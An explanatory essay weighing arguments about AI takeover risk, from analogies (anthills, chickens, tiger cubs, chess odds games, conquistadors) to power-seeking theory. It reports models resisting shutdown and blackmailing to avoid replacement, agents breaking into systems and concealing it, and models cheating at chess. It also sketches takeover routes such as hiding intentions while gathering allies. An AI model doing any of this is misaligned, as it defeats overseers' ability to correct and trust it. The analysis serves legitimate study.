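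Hawking largely agreed. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he replied. A superintelligent system would be extremely good at achieving its goals, which would be bad for people if those goals did not match theirs. He asked the teacher to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood an area with an anthill in it. The person in charge doesn't hate ants and may never think about them, but the ants drown anyway. Hawking reused the passage in his last book, published after his death in 2018, and the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quoted it.

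The ants drown because the project changes the place where they live and their loss counts for too little in the manager's decision. Even a manager who cared slightly about ants might let them drown if the project was valuable and protecting them was expensive. Such a manager might move the nest if that took five minutes, but not if it cost a million pounds.

The comparison supports a prediction of extinction less well. People have flooded, ploughed and paved over anthills for thousands of years, yet Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive. No human project has covered all the land where ants can live. An indifferent machine would kill everyone only if its project changed conditions almost everywhere, for example by taking over farmland or altering the atmosphere. A superintelligence might be capable of that, but predicting extinction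 also requires assuming that its plans would be that large.

### Hinton's chicken

Hinton's best-known animal comparison comes from an episode of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that The Singju Post dates to 16 June 2025. According to Metacast's transcript, *Godfather of AI*, he said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the "apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken". He repeated the advice in late September 2026 in CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, adding that people are so used to being the most intelligent that they can't imagine anything else.

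Hinton's comparison with chickens concerns subordination rather than extinction. People want chickens and keep more than 20 billion alive at any time, which makes the chicken one of the most numerous birds ever. But people also decide where chickens live, what they eat and when they die.

People keep chickens for their eggs and meat. A superintelligence would need a similar use for people, and it is hard to think of one that would last. While machines depended on human workers to run power stations and chip factories, they would have a reason to keep those workers alive and cooperative. That reason would disappear once robots could do the work more cheaply, and people would then be closer to the position of the ants.

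Hinton made a different point on CNN, where he also compared people with chickens. According to *אבי הבינה המלאכותית" מזהיר*, a report on the Israeli news site Srugim, he imagined a system as far above people in intelligence as people are above chickens. He said it would be pointless to ask how to stop such a system if it wanted to be rid of us, so we would have to ask how to make sure it never wanted to.

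### Hinton's tiger cub

In April 2025 Hinton told CBS that the best way to understand the danger of AI emotionally is to think of people as being like the owner of a "really cute tiger cub". Nolan (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, quotes his advice to worry unless you can be very sure it's "not gonna want to kill you when it's grown up". In the same interview he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20% and called the figure a "wild guess".

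The owner of a tiger cub, like Bostrom's sparrows with their owl, can't be sure what the animal will want as an adult. An owner can learn little from a cub's play about how the adult will behave, and by the time the owner finds out, the tiger may be too strong to stop.

The tiger is an odd choice for an argument about intelligence, though. People are much more intelligent than tigers, but an adult tiger can still kill its keeper, so the example does not suggest that the more intelligent side wins. Owners also know why a tiger might attack, since its ancestors lived by killing large animals. A critic can reasonably object that Hinton chose an animal with a dangerous instinct, when the dispute is over whether a machine would have one.

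| Comparison | How people come to harm | What would protect them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthill | They are in the way of a machine's project | The machine gives their interests enough weight |
| Chicken | A machine controls them because it has a use for them | They keep enough power to refuse |
| Tiger cub | A machine turns out to want something its makers did not expect | Its makers find out what it will want while they can still change it |

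By September 2026, Hinton was focusing on what AI would want. He told the BBC that people have to design AI "so that it won't want to" get rid of them, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. He has also proposed building AI to care for people as a mother does.

### Why intelligence might not bring kindness

These comparisons are worrying only if a highly intelligent machine might not care about people. Bostrom argues that it might not in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means. One of his examples is a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

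Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. These skills would help a machine find the fastest way to count sand, but they would not lead it to conclude that counting sand is pointless. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal, or a highly intelligent one that wanted above all to be stupid and so would soon lose its intelligence.

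Bostrom's thesis rules out only the assumption that intelligence by itself will give a machine good goals. It does not show which goals are likely. A superintelligence that cares only about sand may be possible without being at all likely, since nobody is trying to build one. Predicting what real machines will care about requires studying how engineers train them.

Some philosophers do assume this, or something close to it. Rendall and colleagues discuss the suggestion that a superintelligence might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. They reply that this requires all sufficiently intelligent minds to converge on the same moral truths, which is disputed. They add that a machine could recognise those truths and still not act on them. Many people, for example, believe their own eating habits are wrong but don't change them.

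Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different objection to the thesis in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argue that the usual case for existential risk relies on two notions of intelligence. The prediction that machines will outthink people and escape control requires general intelligence, which includes everything people can do with their minds. The claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal requires instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. But people can also ask whether their goals are worth having. A machine that could not do this would lack part of general intelligence. If a machine could do this, we could not assume that it would keep counting sand.

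If Müller and Cannon are right, the argument is invalid because its premises use different notions of intelligence, though they do not conclude that AI is safe. A defender can reply by using one broad notion of intelligence throughout and granting that the machine can question its goals. But an agent needs a standard to judge a goal, and a machine can only use the standards it has. People who give up an ambition after reflection usually do so because it conflicts with something else they care about, such as their family. A machine that cared only about sand would have no such conflict.

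This reply shows how a reflective machine could keep a terrible goal, but not that one would. Companies train language models on human writing, so a model may pick up many of the concerns that make people reconsider their goals. Whether those concerns would guide its actions is an empirical question, and Müller and Cannon are right that no definition of intelligence can settle it.

### Understanding an order and caring about it

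Hinton's usual example of harm without malice is a machine asked to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. On CBS he said an intelligent machine would work out that the best way to do so is to get rid of people.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that such stories depict the machine as both brilliant and stupid. He thinks a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely be clever enough to understand what people meant. He considers the ability to choose an action that balances conflicting aims part of intelligence.

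Hinton has accepted some of this. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports a fuller version of the example from an interview with *The Atlantic*. Hinton said that a moderately intelligent system would decide to get rid of people, but that a "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. On this account, the danger from misunderstanding is greatest at moderate intelligence and falls as machines become smarter.

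Rendall and colleagues point out the further danger that a system might recognise what its designers want but follow the objective they gave it anyway. A tax lawyer can know what a legislature intended and still advise a client to use a loophole. Pinker's objection works against a machine that misunderstands its instructions, but not against one that understands them and disregards their purpose. Hinton thinks current systems are closer to the second kind. He told *The Atlantic* that their main concern is to achieve "whatever goal you give them", rather than human well-being.

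Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research programme and now invests in AI companies, doubts that any such mistake could grow into a catastrophe. He told CBS that these scenarios assume tiny errors grow enormous while nobody pays attention for about a decade. This is a good objection to stories about a machine slowly removing the world's oxygen unnoticed. But it depends on engineers being able to see and correct the error, so it would be much weaker against a system that hid what it was doing.

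### Why different goals call for the same means

Orthogonality leaves a machine's final goals open, but those goals may matter less than one would expect if most of them call for similar means. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He began with a robot built only to play good chess. Unless its designers take precautions, he claimed, it will resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot doesn't fear death, but it can't win games while switched off, and more computers would let it calculate more moves.

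Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some means would help an agent with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The means he listed are surviving, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

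The least obvious item is keeping the same goals. A mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about them, even if it also made her happier, because by her present standards the result would be terrible. A machine whose goal is to win at chess would have the same kind of reason to resist an engineer who planned to change that goal. This is partly why Bostrom thinks people may have only one chance to get such a machine's goals right.

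Hinton describes the same process, in which a machine given a goal will derive subgoals. He told *The Atlantic* that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it, but that a much more intelligent machine would often take control simply because "that’s the way to get stuff done". Similarly, a parent who is late for school takes over tying a child's shoelaces without any wish to dominate the child.

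### A theorem about seeking power

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and four colleagues expressed part of this reasoning mathematically. They model the world as a set of states with possible moves between them. A goal assigns each state a numerical value, and an optimal policy is a rule that always chooses the moves leading to the most value.

A small example contains the main idea. An agent has to choose between shutting down and continuing. Shutting down leads to outcome A. Continuing lets it pick any one of outcomes B, C and D. We give the agent a goal at random, by drawing a separate number between 0 and 1 for each of the four outcomes. The agent will choose to shut down only if A has the highest number. All four outcomes are equally likely to come first, so

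P(shutting down is best) = 1/4

P(continuing is best) = 3/4

If continuing leads to n outcomes instead of three, the chance that continuing is best is n/(n + 1), which is 99% when n is 99. The calculation does not assume a survival instinct. The agent usually continues because most of the things it might want are available only if it does.

The numbers do not have to come from any particular distribution. Any four different values, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. A gets the highest value in six of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18, so three times as many assignments favour continuing as favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for larger worlds. When one choice leads to a set of outcomes that contains a copy of everything the other choice offers, and more besides, that choice is optimal for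 most goals, counted in this way.

They also define power as the value an agent could get from its position, averaged over many possible goals. In the example, an agent that has shut down can expect 0.5. An agent that has continued and can still choose among three outcomes can expect 0.75, the average of the highest of three random numbers. Seeking power in this sense means keeping good options open. This can be harmless, as when a student picks a broad degree because she has not chosen a career.

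The theorem applies to agents that choose perfectly, see the whole state of their world and care enough about the distant future to act for it. No trained system meets all these conditions. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the first condition, extending the result to many agents that choose imperfectly, provided that changing their goals would redirect their behaviour.

A more serious gap is that the theorem counts all assignments of values equally, while training does not produce goals at random. Suppose training makes half of all systems prefer to shut down whenever people ask, and leaves the other half with random goals. Continuing is then best for 37.5% of all systems (0.5 × 0.75), and most systems shut down. Better training would reduce this figure. Training that rewarded systems for finishing their tasks by any means could raise it above 75%.

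The answer also depends on how many outcomes the modeller assigns to each choice. If the agent could leave one of three messages before shutting down, and cared which one people read, each choice would lead to three outcomes and the odds would be even. The theorem also does not distinguish harmful outcomes from harmless ones, so B, C and D could be three ways of arranging a bookshelf.

Turner has warned against using the theorem as evidence about trained systems, but he still worries about AI. CBS News reports that he resigned from Google's AI division in protest in the summer of 2026, and quotes his scenario in which a business asks its AI to make as much money as possible. He said a badly misaligned system that followed the instruction literally might attempt a takeover using drone strikes or a plague. That scenario depends on a specific goal that a company might really give an AI, so it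 doesn't need the assumption that goals are random.

### How far does the convergence reach?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are randomly selected, and uses decision theory to work out which choices it is more likely to make. Much like Turner and colleagues, he finds a bias towards choices that leave more options for later. He also finds a bias towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom predicted.

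He also finds a bias towards leaving less to chance. A gamble's value is an average of its possible results, so it tends to fall in the middle. When an agent compares a long list of options, the best one is therefore more likely to be a sure thing than a gamble.

Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources or improving oneself. Whether these are worthwhile depends on what the agent wants and what it has to give up. An agent that wanted a valley to stay quiet, for example, would have little use for a factory. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

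An outcome can be unlikely even when an agent is biased toward it. If an agent has 1,000 plans to choose from and is ten times as likely to choose the one for seizing power as any other, it will choose that plan only about 1% of the time. Bostrom's defenders can reply that seizing power could be a step in hundreds of those plans. They can also say that they never expected goals to be random. Companies want systems that carry out large projects over long periods, and resources help with most large projects.

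The second reply is a good one, but it makes the worry depend on the kinds of goal that companies give their systems, deliberately or by accident, rather than on the nature of goals in general. A company could decide to build systems with more modest goals.

### Did evolution give people the urge to dominate?

Pinker's more basic objection is that people compete for power because they evolved by natural selection, which is a competition. In his view, intelligence helps a being reach its goals but doesn't supply them, and engineers who design an intelligent machine have no reason to give it a desire for power.

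The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make the same argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Elsewhere, LeCun has supported it by comparing chimpanzees with orangutans. Chimpanzees compete for rank within their groups. Orangutans are also highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and LeCun says they have no desire to dominate. If he is right, the desire comes from how a species lives rather than how intelligent it is.

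In 2015, a biologist on Reddit asked Hawking why a machine would be interested in taking over when, unlike living things, it had not gone through billions of years of selection for reproduction. Hawking agreed that a machine could in principle have any drives or none. He then cited Omohundro's argument that an extremely intelligent AI will probably try to survive and gain resources anyway, because doing so would help it achieve whatever other goals it has, and that this could harm the people whose resources it takes.

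Pinker and Omohundro can both be right. Pinker denies that a machine would want power for its own sake, while Omohundro claims that it would want power as a means to other goals. The difference affects how a machine would behave. Unlike a tyrant who enjoys ruling and never has enough power, a machine that wants power only to finish a job has no use for more than the job requires, or for any afterwards.

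In an online debate in 2019, Stuart Russell gave LeCun the example of a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, its best plan for fetching the coffee includes preventing that if it can. LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself after delivering the cup, and that designers would add other aims to keep it safe. He thought nobody would be foolish enough to leave them out.

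A numerical example shows what they disagree about. The robot gets 100 points for delivering coffee. There is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off, and if nobody does, it delivers the coffee 95% of the time.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.90 × 0.95 × 100 = 85.5 points
- Disable the switch: 0.95 × 100 = 95 points

Disabling the switch is worth 9.5 points. If the designers take away 20 points for touching it, the robot leaves it alone, as LeCun expects. But suppose the robot starts to behave oddly, and the chance that somebody will switch it off rises to 50%. Disabling the switch is then worth 47.5 points, and the penalty is too small to prevent it. The designers would need a penalty large enough for situations they had not foreseen, including those in which people most want the switch to work. They would also need the trained robot to weigh the penalty as they intended.

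The claim that machines do not evolve also needs qualification. Companies and governments keep the systems that serve them best and discard the others. Rendall and colleagues argue that states seeking influence are likely to commission the most powerful systems, and that those that do not prioritize gaining power will tend to lose out to those that do. This is a kind of selection, although people do the selecting and can choose on other grounds. Language models also learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about ambition, revenge and fear of death, and a model could imitate these without having evolved them itself.

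### What tests and incidents suggest about motive

Researchers have recently observed AI systems in situations where doing harm would help them with a task. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 leading models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one version, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Most of the models threatened to reveal the affair in at least some runs, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of its runs.

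Anthropic also varied the reasons a model had to cause harm. Some models behaved badly when threatened with replacement, even if their assigned goal was not in danger. In another scenario, a conflict between the company's plans and the model's assigned goal was enough, without any threat of replacement. When neither was present, the models behaved well. This fits Omohundro's account, in which an agent does harm when harm is useful. But Anthropic designed the situations to leave few harmless options, so the 96% is not an estimate of how often a model would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office.

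Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If the models were simply acting out a familiar kind of story, one would expect more blackmail when they took the situation to be fictional. The result therefore counts against the simplest version of the role-play explanation, although a model's statements are an uncertain guide to what drives its behaviour.

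A series of shutdown tests gives a more mixed picture. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish a set of simple problems, even when explicitly told not to. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version of the test and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown came first. They thought the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more.

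Confusion can't explain every case, since Schlatter and colleagues still found resistance under clear instructions. A general wish to survive also doesn't explain why small changes in wording made so much difference. Resistance became more common when the instructions suggested that the model would never run again, so the models did respond to that prospect, perhaps because human writers usually treat death as something to fear.

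The largest real incident so far took place in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hinton said OpenAI had told the agents to find out how to exploit a software flaw. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have. About 700 joined the attack.

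METR concluded that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the program that scored them worked, rather than to steal the answers. CBS News described the motive more loosely, as a search for information that would help them beat their tests. A student might similarly break into an office to read the marking scheme rather than to steal the answers, but either way the break-in is a means to a better mark. Nothing METR found about the agents' main motive suggests hostility to Hugging Face or to people.

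This is a fairly clear example of harm without malice. It supports part of what Pinker and LeCun say, since the agents did not need an ambition to rule. But they still harmed Hugging Face, just as the people in Hawking's example harm ants without hating them.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", described rogue agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in similar terms. In *Godfather of AI*, Egan (2026) quotes him as saying, "These models are not evil. They’re amoral." Goertzel added that the agents did not know they were cheating and were only trying to complete their goals. This second remark is harder to accept, because Ma reports that the Hugging Face agents conspired to hide what they had done from the researchers, and CBS News reports that some tried to erase their tracks. An agent has no reason to hide something unless it has evidence that someone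 will object.

The concealment suggests that the agents understood what people wanted well enough to anticipate their disapproval, and carried on anyway. That makes them more like the tax lawyer than a machine that misunderstands its orders. The concealment also weakens Ng's argument that people would notice errors and fix them as they arose, although in this case people did find out.

The incident is weaker evidence of where the agents' goals came from. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, makes a system do more of whatever earned it a high score. Rendall and colleagues note that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn high scores. Agents trained this way would have an obvious reason to be interested in a scoring program, and that interest would come from their training rather than being something any intelligent mind would share. If so, engineers might be able to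 change it by rewarding different behaviour. But if the new training punished only the attempts that people caught, it might teach the agents to hide their interest better.

Other incidents are harder to interpret. Egan reports that, in work by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's most advanced model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code, without being told to. The behaviour is alarming, but we can't infer its purpose just from knowing that nobody requested it. The model may have been using forbidden means to complete an assigned task, as the Hugging Face agents apparently were.

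These agents were working on tasks that end, and power is of little use to a system once its test is over, just as LeCun's coffee robot has no reason to guard its off switch after delivering the coffee. An agent that ran a company for ten years would have far more reason to gather money, access and allies early and keep them. Hinton told reporters in August 2026 that he expects "more and more complex intentions" as systems improve. Tests that last a few hours can show whether an agent will break rules to finish a job, but they give it almost no reason to gather power for later.

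## Chess engines and the Spanish conquest: can ability beat resources?

Even a machine with a reason to take control would begin at a disadvantage. People control the factories, armies and power stations, and they have physical access to the computers. Two comparisons suggest that superior ability could overcome this disadvantage. Chess engines beat every human player, and in the early sixteenth century a few hundred Spaniards helped to bring down empires of millions.

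### Predicting the winner but not the moves

People often ask Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, and he answers with an analogy to chess. An amateur playing a champion can predict that they will lose, but can't predict the champion's moves, because anyone who could do that would play as well as the champion. Yudkowsky used Garry Kasparov as the champion in a 2008 essay, and more recently has used Stockfish, a free program that plays far better than any person.

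He and Nate Soares returned to the comparison around the publication of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, the sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", covers how an AI confined to a computer could threaten people and how long it would need to develop a decisive lead in technology.

The chess analogy is a good answer to a sceptic who asks for a detailed plan by which an AI could defeat humanity and then finds a flaw in it. The flaw shows that this plan would fail, but a more capable opponent might have a better one. However, people are confident that Stockfish will win because they have seen it win so many games. Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity, so confidence that it would win has to come from an argument.

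Chess ratings turn a record of past games into a forecast. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If the rating gap is 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. If the gap is 800 points, it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

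TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history. Under the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak would be expected to score a little over one point in a hundred games against it. This is an extrapolation, since engines get their ratings mostly by playing one another.

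Adding more human players probably wouldn't help much. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes a hypothetical game in which all the world's grandmasters work together on one move a day against AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program. Its author would bet his life savings on AlphaZero.

But the formula assumes that both players start with the same pieces. In a conflict with AI, people would start far ahead, as if the engine began a chess game with some of its pieces missing.

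### How much is a queen worth?

Chess players call such a handicap "odds". In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used odds games to test a claim by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concluded that discussing the details of the fight was pointless.

titotal is an amateur with a rating of about 1100. On equal terms, the Elo formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish 14. He removed some of Stockfish's pieces and played it at full strength.

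Grandmasters have played similar games against Komodo, another leading engine. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* reports that Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura in November 2020 after giving him two pawns. The *‘AI chess’ directory* lists a report from the same year that David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it played without a knight.

| What the engine gave up | Human player | Result |
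|---|---|---|
| Two pawns | Nakamura, one of the world's best players | Komodo won |
| Knight | Smerdon, a grandmaster | Smerdon won 5–1 |
| Knight | titotal, an amateur | Stockfish won every game |
| Rook | titotal | titotal won one game in about 50 |
| Two bishops | titotal | titotal won two games out of four |
| Queen | titotal | titotal lost one game in ten |

An extra queen was enough for titotal to beat an engine rated more than 2,400 points above him. He avoided serious blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. On the usual scale, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three, and a pawn one. He started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, he had 27 points against 18, a lead of 50%. Equal exchanges favour the side with more material, and here they also left the engine with fewer pieces for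 setting traps.

An extra rook helped him much less, although a rook is worth nearly as much as two bishops. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so Stockfish could attack as if the sides were equal. By the time titotal could use the rook, he had usually lost most of his advantage. Similarly, an army that takes a month to mobilise is of little use in a conflict that lasts a week.

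Skill also affects how much an advantage is worth. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an international master, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. If people's lead over machines works the same way, its value depends on governments knowing how to use it.

titotal's experiment probably underestimates what ability can do, because Stockfish isn't designed for odds games. It assumes that its opponent will reply well. When every move loses against good replies, Stockfish has little reason to prefer a move that a person would find confusing. Developers have trained versions of another engine, Leela, specifically to play with missing pieces. Players report that one of them gives grandmasters an even game without a knight, and that another does well against strong players without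 a queen.

People can do this too. The grandmaster Aman Hambleton reached a rating of about 2100 on Chess.com while giving up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game. He kept the positions complicated, refused exchanges and relied on his opponents running short of time.

A very strong program can also lose from an equal start. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that could beat the best professionals. Researchers had used another program to search for its weaknesses and found that it often failed to detect when an opponent was slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. Pelrine learned the tactic and used it without a computer's help. The program's rating did not reveal this weakness. But finding it took a great many practice games against the program, and people might not get to play that many against a superintelligence.

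### Why chess may mislead

Chess has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and neither can invent new pieces or persuade the opponent's pieces to switch sides. titotal points out that the real world has secrets, new technology, betrayals and far more possible strategies, and he thinks all of these favour the more intelligent side.

Even the rules of chess constrain only players who follow them. Fortune (2025) reported that when Palisade Research told several AI models to beat the chess engine Stockfish, many cheated, some by overwriting the game's files.

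A chess player also can't decide when the game starts. A machine that expected to lose an open conflict would have a reason to avoid one and could behave well while it gained money, access and allies. titotal's comparison applies best if people discover a hostile machine early. Some readers replied that a capable machine would not reveal itself when it was weakest. That is reasonable, but a machine that has to look harmless can't openly gather resources.

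Other differences favour people. An engine that starts without its queen still has 30 points to its opponent's 39, while a newly built AI might have no weapons, no factories and no legal right to own anything. titotal points out that such an AI would depend on people for its electricity and servers, and that it is hard to "outthink a missile headed for your server farm". People could also have AI systems on their side, and he suggests that a less intelligent AI that people can control might, with their resources, defeat a more intelligent one that they can't.

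Chess also suits computers unusually well. An engine can play millions of practice games against itself, and each ends in a clear win, loss or draw. Nobody can rehearse a coup this way, because no simulation reliably predicts how generals, voters and journalists will react. A machine might still be very good at politics, but the success of chess engines isn't strong evidence of that.

The odds games show that a player with a large enough lead in resources can beat a much better player, and that how large the lead must be depends on the game. They do not show how large a lead people would need against a superintelligence.

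### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Real conflicts provide evidence on this question that chess cannot. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI, described three such conflicts in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He used them to argue against the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called this sort of thinking a simplistic model of how conquest works.

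Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and added the survivors to his army. He and his local allies captured the capital in 1521.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He arranged a meeting with the emperor, ambushed him and then gave orders through him.

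Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan the capture of the main ports of the Indian Ocean. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo says Afonso had carried out the plan by 1513, which is a little generous, since Afonso attacked Aden that year and failed to take it.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world even with few resources, only somewhat better technology, little knowledge of the place and serious quarrels among its leaders. He doesn't think equipment alone explains the results. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and gone home.

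Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors also had greater strategic and diplomatic skill, which came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for generations, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's intelligence might give it the same advantage without the experience.

Much of the evidence for this skill comes from the conquerors themselves. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, explains that the Spaniards' letters and memoirs presented a campaign of exploitation as a just war. Cortés had disobeyed the governor of Cuba and needed the king's approval, so he had good reason to make lucky events look planned.

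We can't tell from three successes how often such attempts fail. Kokotajlo argues that he did not pick unusual cases, since it would be a strange coincidence for three such conquerors to come from the same small region at about the same time. He adds that the conquistadors had few failures. Some of those failures were disastrous, however. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that Cortés defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. This doesn't refute a claim about what is "occasionally possible", but someone estimating the risk from AI needs to know how often such attempts succeed.

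### Disease and allies

The main objection to Kokotajlo's essay is that smallpox was a large part of why the Spanish won. In the discussion below the essay, Matthew Barnett argued that diseases from Europe and Africa destroyed American societies whose people had no immunity. He pointed out that Europeans conquered little of Africa's interior until the late nineteenth century, although he thought many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas.

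Disease helped the Spaniards. Smallpox killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac within a few months of his taking power in 1520. An epidemic probably also killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, and his sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. If an AI took over only after an epidemic or a war had weakened the world's governments, its ability would explain only part of its success.

Kokotajlo replied that disease had nothing to do with Afonso's victories. He also argued that even if disease killed 90% of a society 10,000 times the size of an invading force, the force would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one. Barnett objected that losing so many people may destroy nearly all of a society's power, because the survivors can no longer feed themselves or organise an army.

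The timing of the epidemics partly supports Kokotajlo. Cortés took the emperor hostage in 1519, before smallpox reached central Mexico. Estimates that 90% or more of the population of the Americas died cover many decades and several epidemics, so the death toll was much lower when Tenochtitlan fell. Kokotajlo originally said his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this caveat after reading three histories of the conquests.

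His own figures suggest a different problem, which is that Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army in the final attack on Tenochtitlan. Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies. The biggest group of allies came from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. The allies were as vulnerable to smallpox as the Aztecs, so disease doesn't easily explain why one side won. But it helps to explain why the Spaniards, who were mostly immune, could dominate both sides afterwards.

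Historians disagree about how to weigh these causes. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises disease and divisions among indigenous peoples more than Spanish steel. Camilla Townsend puts more weight on technology, including the ships that kept bringing new people and supplies. Neither thinks a handful of brilliant men achieved the conquest by themselves.

Cortés could not have won without the help of tens of thousands of local people, and an AI would likewise need human help, at least at first. People could refuse to give it, but the Tlaxcalans didn't refuse Cortés. They had good reasons to want the Aztecs defeated, and couldn't easily have known how many more Spaniards would come. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might begin as a conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end its advisers are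 making the decisions.

A company or government could accept an AI's help against a rival for the same kind of reason. Even knowing what happened to Tlaxcala, it might consider the rival the more urgent danger.

Some people who make the comparison imagine humans as the conquerors and AI as a weapon they control. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks and others that a country with the only superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The conquests can't show whether people would keep control of a superintelligence, because the conquistadors' steel swords had no goals of their own.

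### Conquered countries became independent again

AI Impacts raises the objection that more powerful countries don't usually wipe out the people they control, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. If machines took control the way empires did, people might one day regain it.

Mexico became independent in 1821, three hundred years after Tenochtitlan fell, but this didn't restore what the Aztecs had lost. Many of the leaders of the independence movement were descendants of Spanish settlers, and the new country's main language was Spanish. More than a million people still speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, so the conquest was not an extinction, but it was permanent for the people who lived under Spanish rule.

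Colonies became independent because wars in Europe weakened the empires and colonised people learned to use their rulers' weapons and political methods. Japan avoided colonisation in the nineteenth century by adopting Western industry and arms within a few decades. This was possible because the West's advantage lay in knowledge and equipment, which one group of people can learn or acquire from another. People could not catch up with a more intelligent machine by studying its methods if they could not understand them, and the machine's advantage might also grow every year.

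Independence movements are therefore good evidence that one human society rarely dominates another forever, but weak evidence that people could recover control from machines.

### Why intelligence may not bring power

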